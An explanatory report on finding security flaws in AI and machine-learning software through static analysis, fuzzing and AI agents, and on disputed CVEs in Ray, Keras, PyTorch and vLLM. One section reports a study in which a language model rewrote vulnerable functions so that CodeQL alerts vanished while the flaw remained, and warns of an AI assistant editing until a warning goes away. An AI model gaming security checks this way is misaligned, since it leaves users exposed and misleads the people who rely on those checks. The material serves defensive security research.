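A large project may have thousands of possible routes from sources to sinks. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and can trace many of these routes automatically. They mark data from a source as tainted, follow it through the program, and raise an alert if it reaches a sink without passing through a suitable check. A rule or query for the invented download function would need these parts:

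| Part | In the download function |
|---|---|
| Source | The name the user sends |
| Steps that pass the taint on | `unquote` and `os.path.join` |
| Sink | The path given to `open` |
| Sanitizer, which CodeQL calls a barrier | The check that the path is inside the folder |

The sanitizer needs care. If someone listed the first fix's check as a sanitizer, the alert would disappear and the flaw would remain.

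Semgrep compares patterns with the source text, so it can examine a project without building it. According to Trail of Bits' *Semgrep*, it is usually the first tool an auditor runs. In a taint rule, the researcher writes patterns for the sources, sinks and sanitizers, and Semgrep treats the output of a function given tainted data as tainted. The free version follows data only within one function. If the download function passed the name to a helper function that opened the file, the researcher would need the paid version to trace it.

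CodeQL, which GitHub develops, first turns the code into a database. Researchers then write queries that can follow data through the whole project. For outside libraries, CodeQL normally relies on models, which are short descriptions of how each function handles data, rather than reading the library's code. If a function has no model, CodeQL treats it as passing no taint. It is therefore likely to miss some flaws in code that uses libraries it has no models for, while Semgrep's default is likely to produce more false alarms.

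Trail of Bits' *CodeQL* recommends starting with Semgrep if time is short, CodeQL doesn't support the language, the researcher can't get all the code or build it, or the flaw is simple enough to find without following data between functions. CodeQL may also need a paid licence for code that isn't open source.

### GitHub's search through Gradio applications

When Budzynska began the Gradio research, CodeQL had no model of Gradio. It could detect a dangerous system command in an application, but it didn't treat Gradio's text boxes and sliders as sources of untrusted input.

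A Gradio developer writes a Python function and attaches it to a web page. Budzynska modelled two common ways to do this: the `Interface` class, which builds a whole page around one function, and a button that calls a function when clicked. In both cases the query finds the attached function and treats all its inputs as sources. For a first test, Budzynska chose `os.system`, which runs system commands, as the sink. The query raised six alerts on a set of deliberately vulnerable examples.

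Some applications pass ten or more inputs to one function, so it can be hard to tell which box on the page an alert refers to. Budzynska added a step that links each item in the list of inputs to the matching function parameter. The alert can then show the whole path, starting from the text box.

Budzynska added these models to CodeQL's shared library. Almost all of CodeQL's Python security queries use the same general list of sources, so queries for SQL injection or path traversal could now recognise Gradio inputs too. GitHub also has a service that runs one query on up to 1,000 public projects at once. Budzynska had used it to find 11 vulnerabilities by the time the article appeared, in several projects including AUTOMATIC1111's stable-diffusion-webui, a very popular interface for generating images.

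This is a good result for a few pages of queries, but GitHub doesn't say how many alerts Budzynska had to read to find the 11 flaws, so it is hard to estimate how much manual work the tool saved. Developers can fix command injection in such an application the usual way, by keeping users' values separate from the command.

### What static analysis misses

Scanners often report many problems that don't matter. Siddiq and colleagues ran three scanners on the custom code that comes with models. On Hugging Face, 78% of the findings from Bandit, a scanner for Python, were about `assert` statements, which programmers use to test their assumptions and which are usually harmless. Semgrep's findings on the same site were mostly about unsafe deserialization. The researchers had already narrowed the files to those that could run when someone loaded a model, which left 67,009 of 128,487. McInerney treats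 scanner results only as hints about where to read, since most can't be exploited.

Missed flaws are harder to notice. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites a test in which six analysers for C code missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities. Analysers also struggle with programs that mix languages. Ollama's Go code, for example, passes data to C and C++ code, and FuzzingLabs found a flaw where the C++ code relied on sizes that the Go code hadn't checked. Some newer analysers use language models to supply missing rules, but *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) finds that even these are mostly designed for programs in one language.

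Sometimes CodeQL misses a flaw because of the researcher's own setup. Trail of Bits' *CodeQL Analysis* warns that a build that reuses saved results can create an empty database and still report success. Many projects also wrap database calls and system commands in their own functions, and CodeQL may lose track of the data there until somebody models those functions. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 5* describes a Gradio query that found nothing because its author had named the dangerous call, rather than the data passed to it, as the sink. It is sensible to test a new query on a program with a known flaw before trusting a result of zero.

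An alert that disappears after a change is also weak evidence of a fix. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) took 172 vulnerable routes that CodeQL had found in JavaScript packages. They gave a language model each alert and asked it to rewrite one function in a natural-looking way that kept the flaw. With three attempts per route, the model made the alert disappear for 26.2% of the routes. In one case, the rewritten code built the same system command by joining a list of pieces instead of adding text together, and CodeQL did not model that way of joining.

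When the same language model tidied the functions without seeing the alerts, none of the alerts disappeared. So ordinary maintenance is probably not very dangerous. The risk is greater when a developer or an AI assistant keeps editing until the warning goes away. Cao and colleagues studied only JavaScript, so the rate for Python projects could be quite different. But a researcher who reads "fixed a CodeQL alert" in a project's history has a good reason to look at that change.

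### Using one flaw to find others

Variant analysis uses a known flaw as a pattern for finding similar ones. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 2* (2023) lists it among the main uses of CodeQL. The researcher describes the mistake in general terms, such as "a program unpickles data from a network socket", then searches for it in the rest of the project and in any other projects that may share its code. Oligo Security's ShadowMQ research used this method successfully.

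A search pattern that matches only the exact line of flawed code finds nothing but copies of it, while one that matches every use of pickle also returns hundreds of harmless ones. Researchers often start with a query that finds only the original flaw, then relax one condition at a time until most of the results are false positives.

Looking for repeats seems worthwhile. Afonso and colleagues found that 125 of 278 advisories in 2026 (45%) reported a class of flaw already patched in the same JavaScript package, compared with at most 10% in any year up to 2024. The AI agent OpenClaw accounted for about 40% of the repeats, but without it the share was still 34%. The median gap since the previous advisory was 11 days in AI agents and tools, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries. The short gaps could mean that the first fixes were too narrow, or that many people were examining popular new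 projects at the same time.

Security patches are a good place to look for variants, because each one shows which mistake the maintainers noticed. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) examined 25,113 CVEs in open-source software and found 1,646 with more than one patch. In about half of these, the maintainers were applying a fix to several versions or projects. But in 641 cases an earlier patch had been incomplete, and in 119 it had introduced a new bug. One reason for incomplete patches is that a report often describes only one way to reach the flaw, so the maintainers fix that one first.

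The true number of incomplete fixes is probably higher, since Qi and colleagues could count only those that somebody had noticed and recorded. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) cites an estimate that 12% of all security fixes are incomplete. It examines 26 incomplete fixes in Linux and describes two more, previously unreported, that were found with a tool that compares the structure of patches.

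In one example from Qi and colleagues, a part of Linux read a count from a disk and used it without a limit. The first patch rejected any count above a maximum, but the program stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could turn negative and pass the test. A second patch changed the form 18 days later. Someone reading the first patch could have found the problem by asking which values would still get through. A researcher can also look for another function that performs the same operation without the new check, or for code that changes the data after the check.

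The version an advisory lists as patched needs testing too. Afonso and colleagues found 94 advisories whose proof still worked on that version. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, but two packages, each downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a week, were still vulnerable in their newest releases. The researchers are reporting both privately and have not named them. Until a correction appears, users of such a package can't know that the update didn't protect them.

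### Targets that resisted

A researcher can lose weeks of work when a project's code changes. About four weeks before the Pwn2Own contest, FuzzingLabs found a memory error in how Ollama handled model files by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. The team had almost finished a working attack when Ollama's maintainers rewrote a large part of the code, two weeks before the contest. The rewrite removed the error, apparently without any announcement. A researcher on such a fast-moving project has to keep testing the latest version. Holding back a flaw for a contest is risky and leaves users exposed in the meantime.

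FuzzingLabs demonstrated an attack on Triton, which put a model's name into a system command without checking it, so a crafted name could add its own command. But NVIDIA already knew about this flaw, CVE-2025-23316, and fixed it in September 2025. According to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, before the contest NVIDIA had assigned four engineers to examine its two products in it, and they had found more than 20 bugs. Of the seven attempts on Triton, four used flaws NVIDIA already knew about, two failed, and one succeeded with something new.

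Nobody entered an attack on Ollama or on pgvector, an extension that lets the PostgreSQL database search embeddings. That doesn't show these two were the most secure, because the contest required a complete working attack by a fixed date. FuzzingLabs had found plenty of smaller problems in Ollama that didn't qualify.

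## What do fuzzing and AI models add to the search?

FuzzingLabs found its memory error in Ollama by fuzzing, which doesn't require anyone to guess where the mistake is. Language models work more like human reviewers. They read the code to identify possible mistakes, and newer models also run the program to check whether those mistakes are real.

### How a fuzzer gets past the first check

A simple fuzzer sends random bytes to a program and waits for a crash. This rarely gets far, because most programs reject random bytes at the first check, and the code behind that check never runs. A coverage-guided fuzzer does better by recording which branches of the code each input reaches. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

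1. Take an input from a queue, such as a small, valid file.
2. Change a few of its bytes.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the changed input reached a new branch, add it to the queue.
5. If the program crashed, keep the input for someone to examine.

After millions of rounds, the queue contains inputs that get past many checks. The researcher also has to supply a harness, a small program that converts the fuzzer's bytes into the input format the target accepts, calls the target and checks the result. Researchers can catch more errors by building the target with a sanitizer, a tool that reports any attempt to use memory the program shouldn't touch. Without one, the program may keep running with damaged data without anyone noticing the error.

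### Why machine-learning libraries are hard to fuzz

Most functions in PyTorch or TensorFlow take tensors. A tensor is an array of values with a data type, a number of dimensions, and a size for each dimension, and each function has its own rules about which combinations it accepts. TensorFlow's convolution function, which slides a small grid of numbers over a picture, needs two four-dimensional tensors with compatible shapes and one of six data types, plus a list of exactly four step sizes that begins and ends with 1. Random bytes almost never satisfy all these rules, so the function rejects them before reaching its kernel, the fast C++ or GPU code that does the arithmetic, where memory errors are most likely.

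*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) avoided part of this problem by fuzzing the kernels directly. C++ code states the type of every argument, so the tool could change each value according to its type. When a kernel crashed, the tool wrote a short Python program to reproduce the crash through the library's normal interface. The developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch fixed 61 flaws that IvySyn found, and 39 of them received CVEs.

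A later tool, TitanFuzz, used a language model to generate the inputs, which was slow. FlashFuzz, by Qin and colleagues, used a model only to write each function's harness from the library's documentation, and left the rest to an ordinary fuzzer. On the 469 PyTorch functions that both tools could test, with ten minutes for each, TitanFuzz produced about 207,000 inputs and FlashFuzz produced 244 million. Google (2024) had been using models to write and repair harnesses for general open-source software since 2023.

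A FlashFuzz harness can turn almost any bytes into a tensor by using remainders. In one example from the paper, it reads them like this:

| Bytes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First byte: 19 | Remainder after dividing by 12 is 7 | Data type number 7, 32-bit decimals |
| Second byte: 10 | Remainder after dividing by 4 is 2 | Two dimensions |
| Next eight bytes | Remainders after dividing by 16 are 3 and 4 | A grid of 3 by 4 |
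| The rest | None | The 12 values in the grid |

Qin and colleagues ran FlashFuzz for eight hours on each of 1,151 PyTorch and 662 TensorFlow functions and reported 47 bugs. The developers confirmed 41 of them (87%) and had fixed eight by the time the paper appeared. They rejected four, mostly because the behaviour matched the documentation or the difference between processors was acceptable.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, wrote the rules for valid inputs as equations. For a convolution, the height of the result depends on the other settings:

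output = (input + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1

Here padding is the number of blank rows added at each edge, kernel is the height of the sliding grid, dilation is the spacing between the grid's rows, and stride is how far the grid moves each time. A picture 128 rows high, with a kernel of 5 and the other settings at 1, gives 126 rows. GPU-Fuzz finds one valid combination using a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of equations. It then rules out values it has already used and runs the solver again, which produces strange but valid combinations that few people would think to test.

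GPU-Fuzz found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's similar library, PaddlePaddle. Developers had confirmed or fixed 12 of them. The drawback is the preparation, as two researchers spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 kinds of operation from the documentation.

### Which crashes are security flaws?

A crash is a security flaw if someone can use it to do something they shouldn't be able to do. Suppose a PyTorch function crashes when the kernel size is very large. If only the furniture shop's engineers can choose that setting, the crash is just a bug, because the program they can crash is their own. If customers can upload their own models to a shared service, one of them might use it to shut the service down for everyone.

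Christou and colleagues had this second situation in mind, where an attacker sends a crafted request to an online service that passes the data to a vulnerable library. But IvySyn only shows that a crash is possible from Python, and somebody still has to check whether a real application lets an outsider supply the value that causes it.

The type of error also affects how serious a bug is. Of the 42 FlashFuzz bugs that developers had confirmed or were still considering, 14 were differences between a CPU and a GPU, such as one giving an error where the other worked. These are usually bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Memory errors are more serious, because an attacker may be able to read or change other data. Seven of the GPU-Fuzz bugs were memory access errors, and five of those damaged or misread memory without causing a crash. Li and colleagues call such errors severe vulnerabilities, but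 they didn't demonstrate an attack using one. Until a library's developers fix such a flaw, a service can limit the sizes and settings it accepts from users and run each customer's model in its own isolated process.

TensorFlow received more than 280 CVE numbers for memory-safety flaws in 2021 and 2022, according to Christou and colleagues. Many of these flaws may have been crashes that few real applications exposed to outsiders.

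Fuzzers that look only for crashes also miss many bugs. Over 35% of the 929 inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues examined had other symptoms, such as wrong output. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn old PyTorch bug reports into tests for similar mistakes elsewhere. The tool found 31 bugs that caused no crash, but seven were misleading messages, and most of the rest don't look like security problems.

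### Model files are an easier target

A program that opens model files takes a string of bytes as input, which is what a fuzzer produces. The harness may need only a few lines to pass the bytes to the loader. It is also usually clear that an outsider can control the input, since people download models from strangers.

Fuzzers are well suited to finding bugs like the one in Ollama, where a false tensor size exposed the program's memory. If a loader uses the values in a GGUF file's header without checking them, changing a few bytes there can make it read or write outside its memory, which a sanitizer will detect.

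Fuzzing files one at a time is less useful for finding flaws that depend on timing. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten flaws they found in llama.cpp, which many programs use to run models on ordinary computers. They found the use-after-free flaws by reading the code. They imagined two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), laid their steps side by side on a timeline, and looked for a moment when one could free memory the other was still using.

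Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched on June 1, 2026, including two use-after-free flaws in the project's server. The researchers' employer, Cyera, has published patches for all five. Operators can also restrict the server to trusted users and leave the option that unloads an idle model disabled.

### From Vulnhuntr to agents

Vulnhuntr, which Protect AI released in October 2024, was an early attempt to have a language model review whole projects. At the time, a model could read only a small part of a large program at once. Vulnhuntr therefore divided the work into steps:

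1. It searched a Python project for files likely to handle users' input.
2. It gave the model one of these files and asked for possible flaws.
3. The model asked to see other functions that the data passed through.
4. Vulnhuntr supplied them until it had the whole chain from the user's input to the server's output.
5. It produced an explanation, a proof of concept and a confidence rating, according to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024).

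Within hours, Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen zero-day flaws in popular open-source AI projects, GBHackers reported. They included SSRF, RCE and file overwriting, the same kinds of flaws that bounty hunters were finding by hand. But Vulnhuntr analysed code without running it, so somebody still had to test its findings.

An agent can do the testing too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected partners. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and separate copies then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and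 wrote either a report with a working proof or a statement that it had found nothing. Another copy read each report and rejected real but trivial problems.

This can be expensive. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

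Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has automated still more of the process. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes NOVA, a system that reproduces each flaw in a clean environment, drafts a patch and writes the report, with no person involved until the final review. In two months, NOVA examined 3,915 projects and confirmed 14,090 flaws, only 85 of which matched flaws already in public sources.

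### What happened to Mythos Preview's findings

Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported have never had an outside review, according to Anthropic's counts for May 22 and November 2, 2026. The November counts also include other Claude models.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
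| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 (6.1% of reported) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number of projects searched at more than 1,000 in May. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the number as 281, but the dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) shows that this was the number of projects with reported flaws.

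Not every reported flaw came from the confirmed group. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports in May, or 71%, without an outside review, sometimes because maintainers had asked for this. Only 467 reports had gone through the full process, so most of the 1,726 confirmed flaws had not yet reached their maintainers. Maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

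The confirmation rate of over 90% probably doesn't apply to all the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, and the company Echo, quoted by Help Net Security, warned that the reviewed flaws were unlikely to be a random sample. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed flaws also include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The share of fixes is low partly because many of the reports are recent.

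Claude's severity ratings are less reliable at the top of the scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, but agreed with only 170 (56%) of its 302 critical ratings. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws with CVEs that maintainers and independent scorers had also rated, and found that only one of the eight flaws Claude had rated critical kept that rating.

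### Is it the model or the system around it?

AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, thinks the model matters less than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a good system chooses the right code to examine, checks the results and earns maintainers' trust, and that many models can do the detection itself. If so, cheap models could examine far more code for the same money. AISLE has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also has results, listing 381 CVEs in 105 projects.

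Fort gave eight small or cheap models a function containing a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and all eight detected it. A subtler OpenBSD flaw was harder: one open model explained it fully, another came close, and one classed the code as robust. In every case Fort had picked out the vulnerable function and supplied some background, so the models' task was much easier than finding the flaw in an entire operating system.

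A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had fixed the function. Fort gave six of the models the fixed version three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. AISLE takes this as further evidence that the surrounding system is essential, since that system has to filter out such errors. But the false reports also make recognising the original flaw weaker evidence of skill than it first appeared.

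The opposite test keeps the system fixed and changes the model. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, roughly twice as many as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. In Unit 42's comparison on 14 projects, the best model found 235 confirmed flaws and the worst found 139, including 93 that no other model found.

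Models therefore seem to differ moderately in how well they find flaws and much more in how well they build attacks. AISLE's argument is strongest for defenders, who usually only need to find and fix flaws. They may do better by running several ordinary models and checking the results carefully than by waiting for access to the strongest one.

### Few documented finds in AI tools

Few public reports from 2026 describe an AI system finding a flaw in an AI or machine-learning tool. Anthropic's dashboard named no such tools in November, but it names projects only after the disclosure period has ended. The clearest case from 2026 is the zero-day flaw in MONAI Label that an intruder's AI agents found and exploited.

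Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* provides better documentation, listing 21 findings in AI software since mid-2025 under 19 CVE numbers. Ten are in research projects from the Chinese company Tencent, where the common mistake was unsafe deserialization, often while loading a saved model. The basic precaution for these projects is to load only files from trusted sources.

Trend Micro's system also found flaws in NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T, software for humanoid robots. In May 2025 it flagged an unsafe deserialization flaw and a way around authentication, and human researchers confirmed both. NVIDIA released patches in August. The researchers studied the patches, suspected they were incomplete, and had the system analyse the new code. The analysis led to a bypass for each patch, and NVIDIA fixed the bypasses in November 2025.

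The small number of public cases doesn't show that AI is bad at finding flaws in AI tools. Anthropic concentrated on software that underpins much of the internet, and only 12 of NOVA's 3,915 projects were in the group that included Python, the language of most AI tools. Researchers who find flaws in these tools may also not mention that a model helped them.

### What each method misses

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
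|---|---|---|
| A person reading the code | Flaws that depend on timing, or on how people use the software | Arithmetic that fails only for unusual sizes |
| Fuzzing | Memory errors and crashes nobody thought to look for | Missing permission checks, and states that random changes rarely reach |
| AI agents | Known kinds of mistakes across a very large amount of code | How serious a flaw is in a real installation |

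A fuzzer can find a memory error that many readers of a GPU kernel have missed, because the arithmetic goes wrong only for certain combinations of sizes, and a reader would have to work through each one. But a missing permission check doesn't crash anything. A server that shows one customer another customer's chat appears to be working normally. A fuzzer can detect this only if someone writes a harness that checks whether each chat belongs to the customer who receives it.

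Fuzzers are also very unlikely to find some memory errors. FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video, divides each frame into numbered slices and used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice would be numbered 65,535 and the decoder would write outside its memory. Researchers fuzzed FFmpeg heavily for years without finding this flaw, because random changes almost never produce such a frame. Mythos Preview found it 16 years after it entered the code. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit, but anyone who decodes strangers' videos should still keep FFmpeg up to date.

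An agent reading the code often can't tell how people run it. In one case, Mythos Preview rated a permission flaw critical, while the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

Only 8% of NOVA's findings were memory, calculation or resource problems, the kinds fuzzers are good at finding. The rest included access-control mistakes, path traversal, code injection and SSRF, which are also among the most common flaws in AI tools. So for a workflow builder or an experiment tracker, an AI review followed by human testing is probably a better use of time than fuzzing. Fuzzing is more useful for model-file loaders, media decoders and GPU kernels, and a language model can write the harness.

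## When is unsafe behaviour a vulnerability, and when is it a design choice?

Maintainers may say their software is working as intended even after a researcher proves that a stranger can use it to run code on someone else's machine. The best-known case in AI software is CVE-2023-48022, the missing login on Ray's job interface that the ShadowRay attackers used. When Haex and McInerney reported their findings in Ray, the developers classed them as informational, and Protect AI did not issue CVEs, as the developers wished. Several CVEs appeared in November 2023 anyway. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still has the label "Disputed" and notes the developers' objection that Ray belongs on a closed network.

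### The maintainers' case

Ray is designed to run the code that people send it, which Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". One reported bug let a malformed web request run code through Ray's dashboard. Anyscale fixed it but declined to call it a vulnerability, because anyone who could send that request could also have asked the dashboard to run the same code directly. In Anyscale's view, security depends on who can reach the cluster, which the owner controls with a firewall. Anyscale therefore described Ray's lack of a login as "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

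Anyscale had also considered adding a login but decided against it, fearing that users would trust it too much and stop isolating their clusters. This is a reasonable worry, but the clusters Anyscale hosted itself did have authentication, according to its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), so the company evidently thought a login was worth having there.

Other projects make similar arguments about their own dangerous features. TensorFlow's security policy describes models as "practically programs", so using a stranger's model amounts to running a stranger's code. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, says the same and adds that PyTorch's features for connecting machines are for internal communication only. For speed, these features accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. vLLM's security guide repeats this warning because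 vLLM uses the same features. Ray's security guide says that "Ray faithfully executes code that is passed to it".

Such a policy also determines which reports the maintainers will accept. PyTorch's developers don't consider anything covered by their advice on safe use to be a vulnerability. TensorFlow's recognise issues as vulnerabilities "only when they occur in scenarios that we outline as safe". Those scenarios include reading a PNG image from an untrusted source, but not a video. A memory error in one of TensorFlow's calculations counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-grade model. Many of the memory flaws that received CVEs in 2021 and 2022 might not qualify under that rule.

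vLLM's *Security Policy* is more flexible. Its maintainers take common defaults into account when they rate a flaw. They generally rate RCE as critical if a remote attacker needs no account, but as high if it is possible only in an advanced setup, such as one spread over several machines.

### The researchers' case

Most people run software with its default settings, so the defaults matter more than the documentation. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* points out that many ready-made templates for installing Ray made the dashboard listen on every network interface. According to Oligo, Ray's official Kubernetes guide also encouraged people to expose the dashboard. A server's owner could therefore break Ray's official security rules by following its Kubernetes guide. The industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't known that the dashboard accepted jobs, though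 Oligo doesn't say how many it consulted.

Even a clear warning may not reach the people who need it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) distinguishes a project's explicit security policy from the implicit one its users assume. A newcomer may think that a model opened with a trusted library can run only that library's code, regardless of what the developers have written in their policy. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running a model's remote code involves.

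vLLM has a limitation that is easy to miss in the same way. An operator can set an API key, but it protects only the addresses under four prefixes, and vLLM's developers warn that many other sensitive endpoints on the same server don't require it. Operators need a firewall or proxy to block those.

A dispute can also hide a flaw from the people it affects. A "disputed" CVE is one that somebody disagrees with, and the CVE Program doesn't take sides, whereas a "rejected" CVE is no longer valid. Leitschuh (2025), in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, explains that the OSV database treated every disputed CVE as withdrawn, as if it had been rejected. GitHub's advisory database had the same problem with the Ray flaw. For almost two years, a company whose scanner relied on OSV could have had an exposed Ray cluster and received no alert. OSV's maintainers corrected the error in 2025,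 which restored between 500 and 600 advisories.

The missing alerts probably didn't help attackers find the flaw. Oligo traced signs of the first attacks to September 5, 2023, nearly three months before the CVE was published. But an alert might have prompted some owners to close the port. GitLab now lists the flaw in its advisory database but tells owners that no solution is available, although a firewall or a login would protect them. It also marks only versions up to 2.49.2 as affected, so a scanner that uses the database would probably miss a newer cluster with no login.

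Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits when customers worry about flaws that scanners miss, which it calls "shadow vulnerabilities". Jericho (2026), in *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities*, criticises Oligo for using the term to advertise its services in a post about another library. The flaw in that library had no CVE, and Oligo apparently neither requested one nor told the developers. The criticism of Oligo's marketing is fair, but it doesn't change the evidence that attackers had taken over Ray clusters.

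### Three questions to ask about a disputed flaw

The two sides often talk past each other because they are answering different questions. It helps to ask these separately:

1. Does the behaviour break a promise the software makes?
2. Can someone without legitimate access trigger it?
3. Would a safe default cost legitimate users much?

| Behaviour | Broken promise? | Open to outsiders? | Cost of a safe default |
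|---|---|---|---|
| Ray accepts jobs without a login | No | Yes, if they can reach the port | Very low on a laptop, moderate on a cluster |
| A library runs a model's code after the user sets `trust_remote_code` | No | Only with the user's permission | None, since the option is already off by default |
| A library runs that code after the user refuses | Yes | Yes, through a malicious model | None |
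| A Keras model runs code despite safe mode | Yes | Yes, through a malicious model | Low, since safe mode is already on by default |
| MLflow accepts requests without a login | No | Yes, if they can reach the server | Moderate, since training jobs need credentials too |

Anyscale was right that Ray did what its documentation promised, but strangers could still use it, as the researchers said. The most useful thing to argue about is therefore how much work a login requires. Oligo reports that Anyscale postponed the feature because it was complex and could break existing installations. According to Ray's development documentation for version 2.61, Ray creates a secret token automatically when an engineer starts it from a script on a laptop. For a cluster set up by hand, somebody has to create the token with one command and copy it to every machine, and to any other computer that submits jobs.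 Programs that collect performance statistics also need the token, unless the owner exempts them. This is a nuisance for a large company during an upgrade, but it seems a modest amount of work to keep strangers off an expensive cluster.

Whether running a model's code through `trust_remote_code` is a vulnerability depends on whether the user allowed it. A user who gives permission has accepted the risk, even if they don't fully understand it. But two files in vLLM hardcoded the permission, so vLLM could run a model's code even after the operator had explicitly refused. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-27893, with a CVSS score of 8.8. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026), the flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 onwards until 0.18.0 fixed it.

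Users can reasonably expect protection from a feature called "safe mode", so a way around Keras safe mode is a vulnerability even if the developers would rather not call it a security boundary. Versions before 2.13 are harder to judge because they had no safe mode and so didn't promise that protection. Google considered its warning about untrusted models sufficient, but the CERT Coordination Center issued CVE-2024-3660 to give users a concrete reason to upgrade. Issuing it seems the better decision, since a safer version already existed and many people didn't know they needed it. It also helps to save and load models in the newer `.keras` format.

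MLflow's missing login resembles Ray's, although MLflow isn't built to run strangers' code. A reasonable compromise would be to require a login only when the owner opens the server to other machines. The webhook flaw of August 2026 was a vulnerability whether or not the login was on, because it bypassed MLflow's own check for private addresses.

Counting only broken promises as vulnerabilities would favour maintainers too much, because they write the promises and could exclude almost any flaw by listing it in a policy. But if every feature that a stranger might reach counted, a job scheduler would always have vulnerabilities. Maintainers should change a dangerous default when it is easy to change, whether or not they call it a vulnerability.

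### Who gets a CVE, a bounty and a patch

In practice, the promise usually decides the outcome:

| CVE | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Ray accepts jobs without a login | Disputed; optional login from version 2.52.0 |
| CVE-2025-34351 | Ray 2.52.0 leaves that login off by default | Rejected; owners should turn the login on |
| CVE-2024-48063 | PyTorch's RemoteModule deserializes data from other machines | Disputed; keep the feature on a private network |
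| CVE-2024-3660 | Older Keras versions run code in a model | Published despite Google's view; upgrade to 2.13 or later |
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch's weights-only loading can run code | Fixed in version 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2025-62593 | A web page can send jobs to Ray on a laptop | Fixed in version 2.52.0 |

Both PyTorch flaws let an attacker run code through deserialization. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* notes that several parties dispute the RemoteModule flaw because the behaviour is intended. PyTorch's developers fixed the weights-only flaw. In the advisory that OSV reproduces, Zhou supports the report by pointing out that PyTorch's own documentation called weights-only mode safe.

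A broken setting can be a vulnerability even if the documentation warns about the risk. According to the OSV advisory, vLLM's developers had told operators to secure the network between machines but still treated the faulty private-address setting as a vulnerability.

A vendor's security model can help get a CVE withdrawn, as happened with CVE-2025-34351. In *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, VulnCheck credits Leitschuh with the finding and scores it 9.3. VulnCheck issued the CVE on November 26, 2025, and withdrew it six days later at MITRE's request. The NVD entry gives two reasons: the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the CVE conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The second reason makes sense, because both CVEs covered largely the same missing login. The first is more troubling, because it lets a vendor's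 own description of its product settle the dispute.

Bounties probably depend on the same distinction. PyTorch's policy links to a Meta page with reward guidelines and a list of things not to report, so a researcher who reports a documented risk may not be paid. TensorFlow's developers ask for an attack scenario showing how the flaw violates their stated assumptions. A researcher who can't write one has probably found something the developers consider a design choice.

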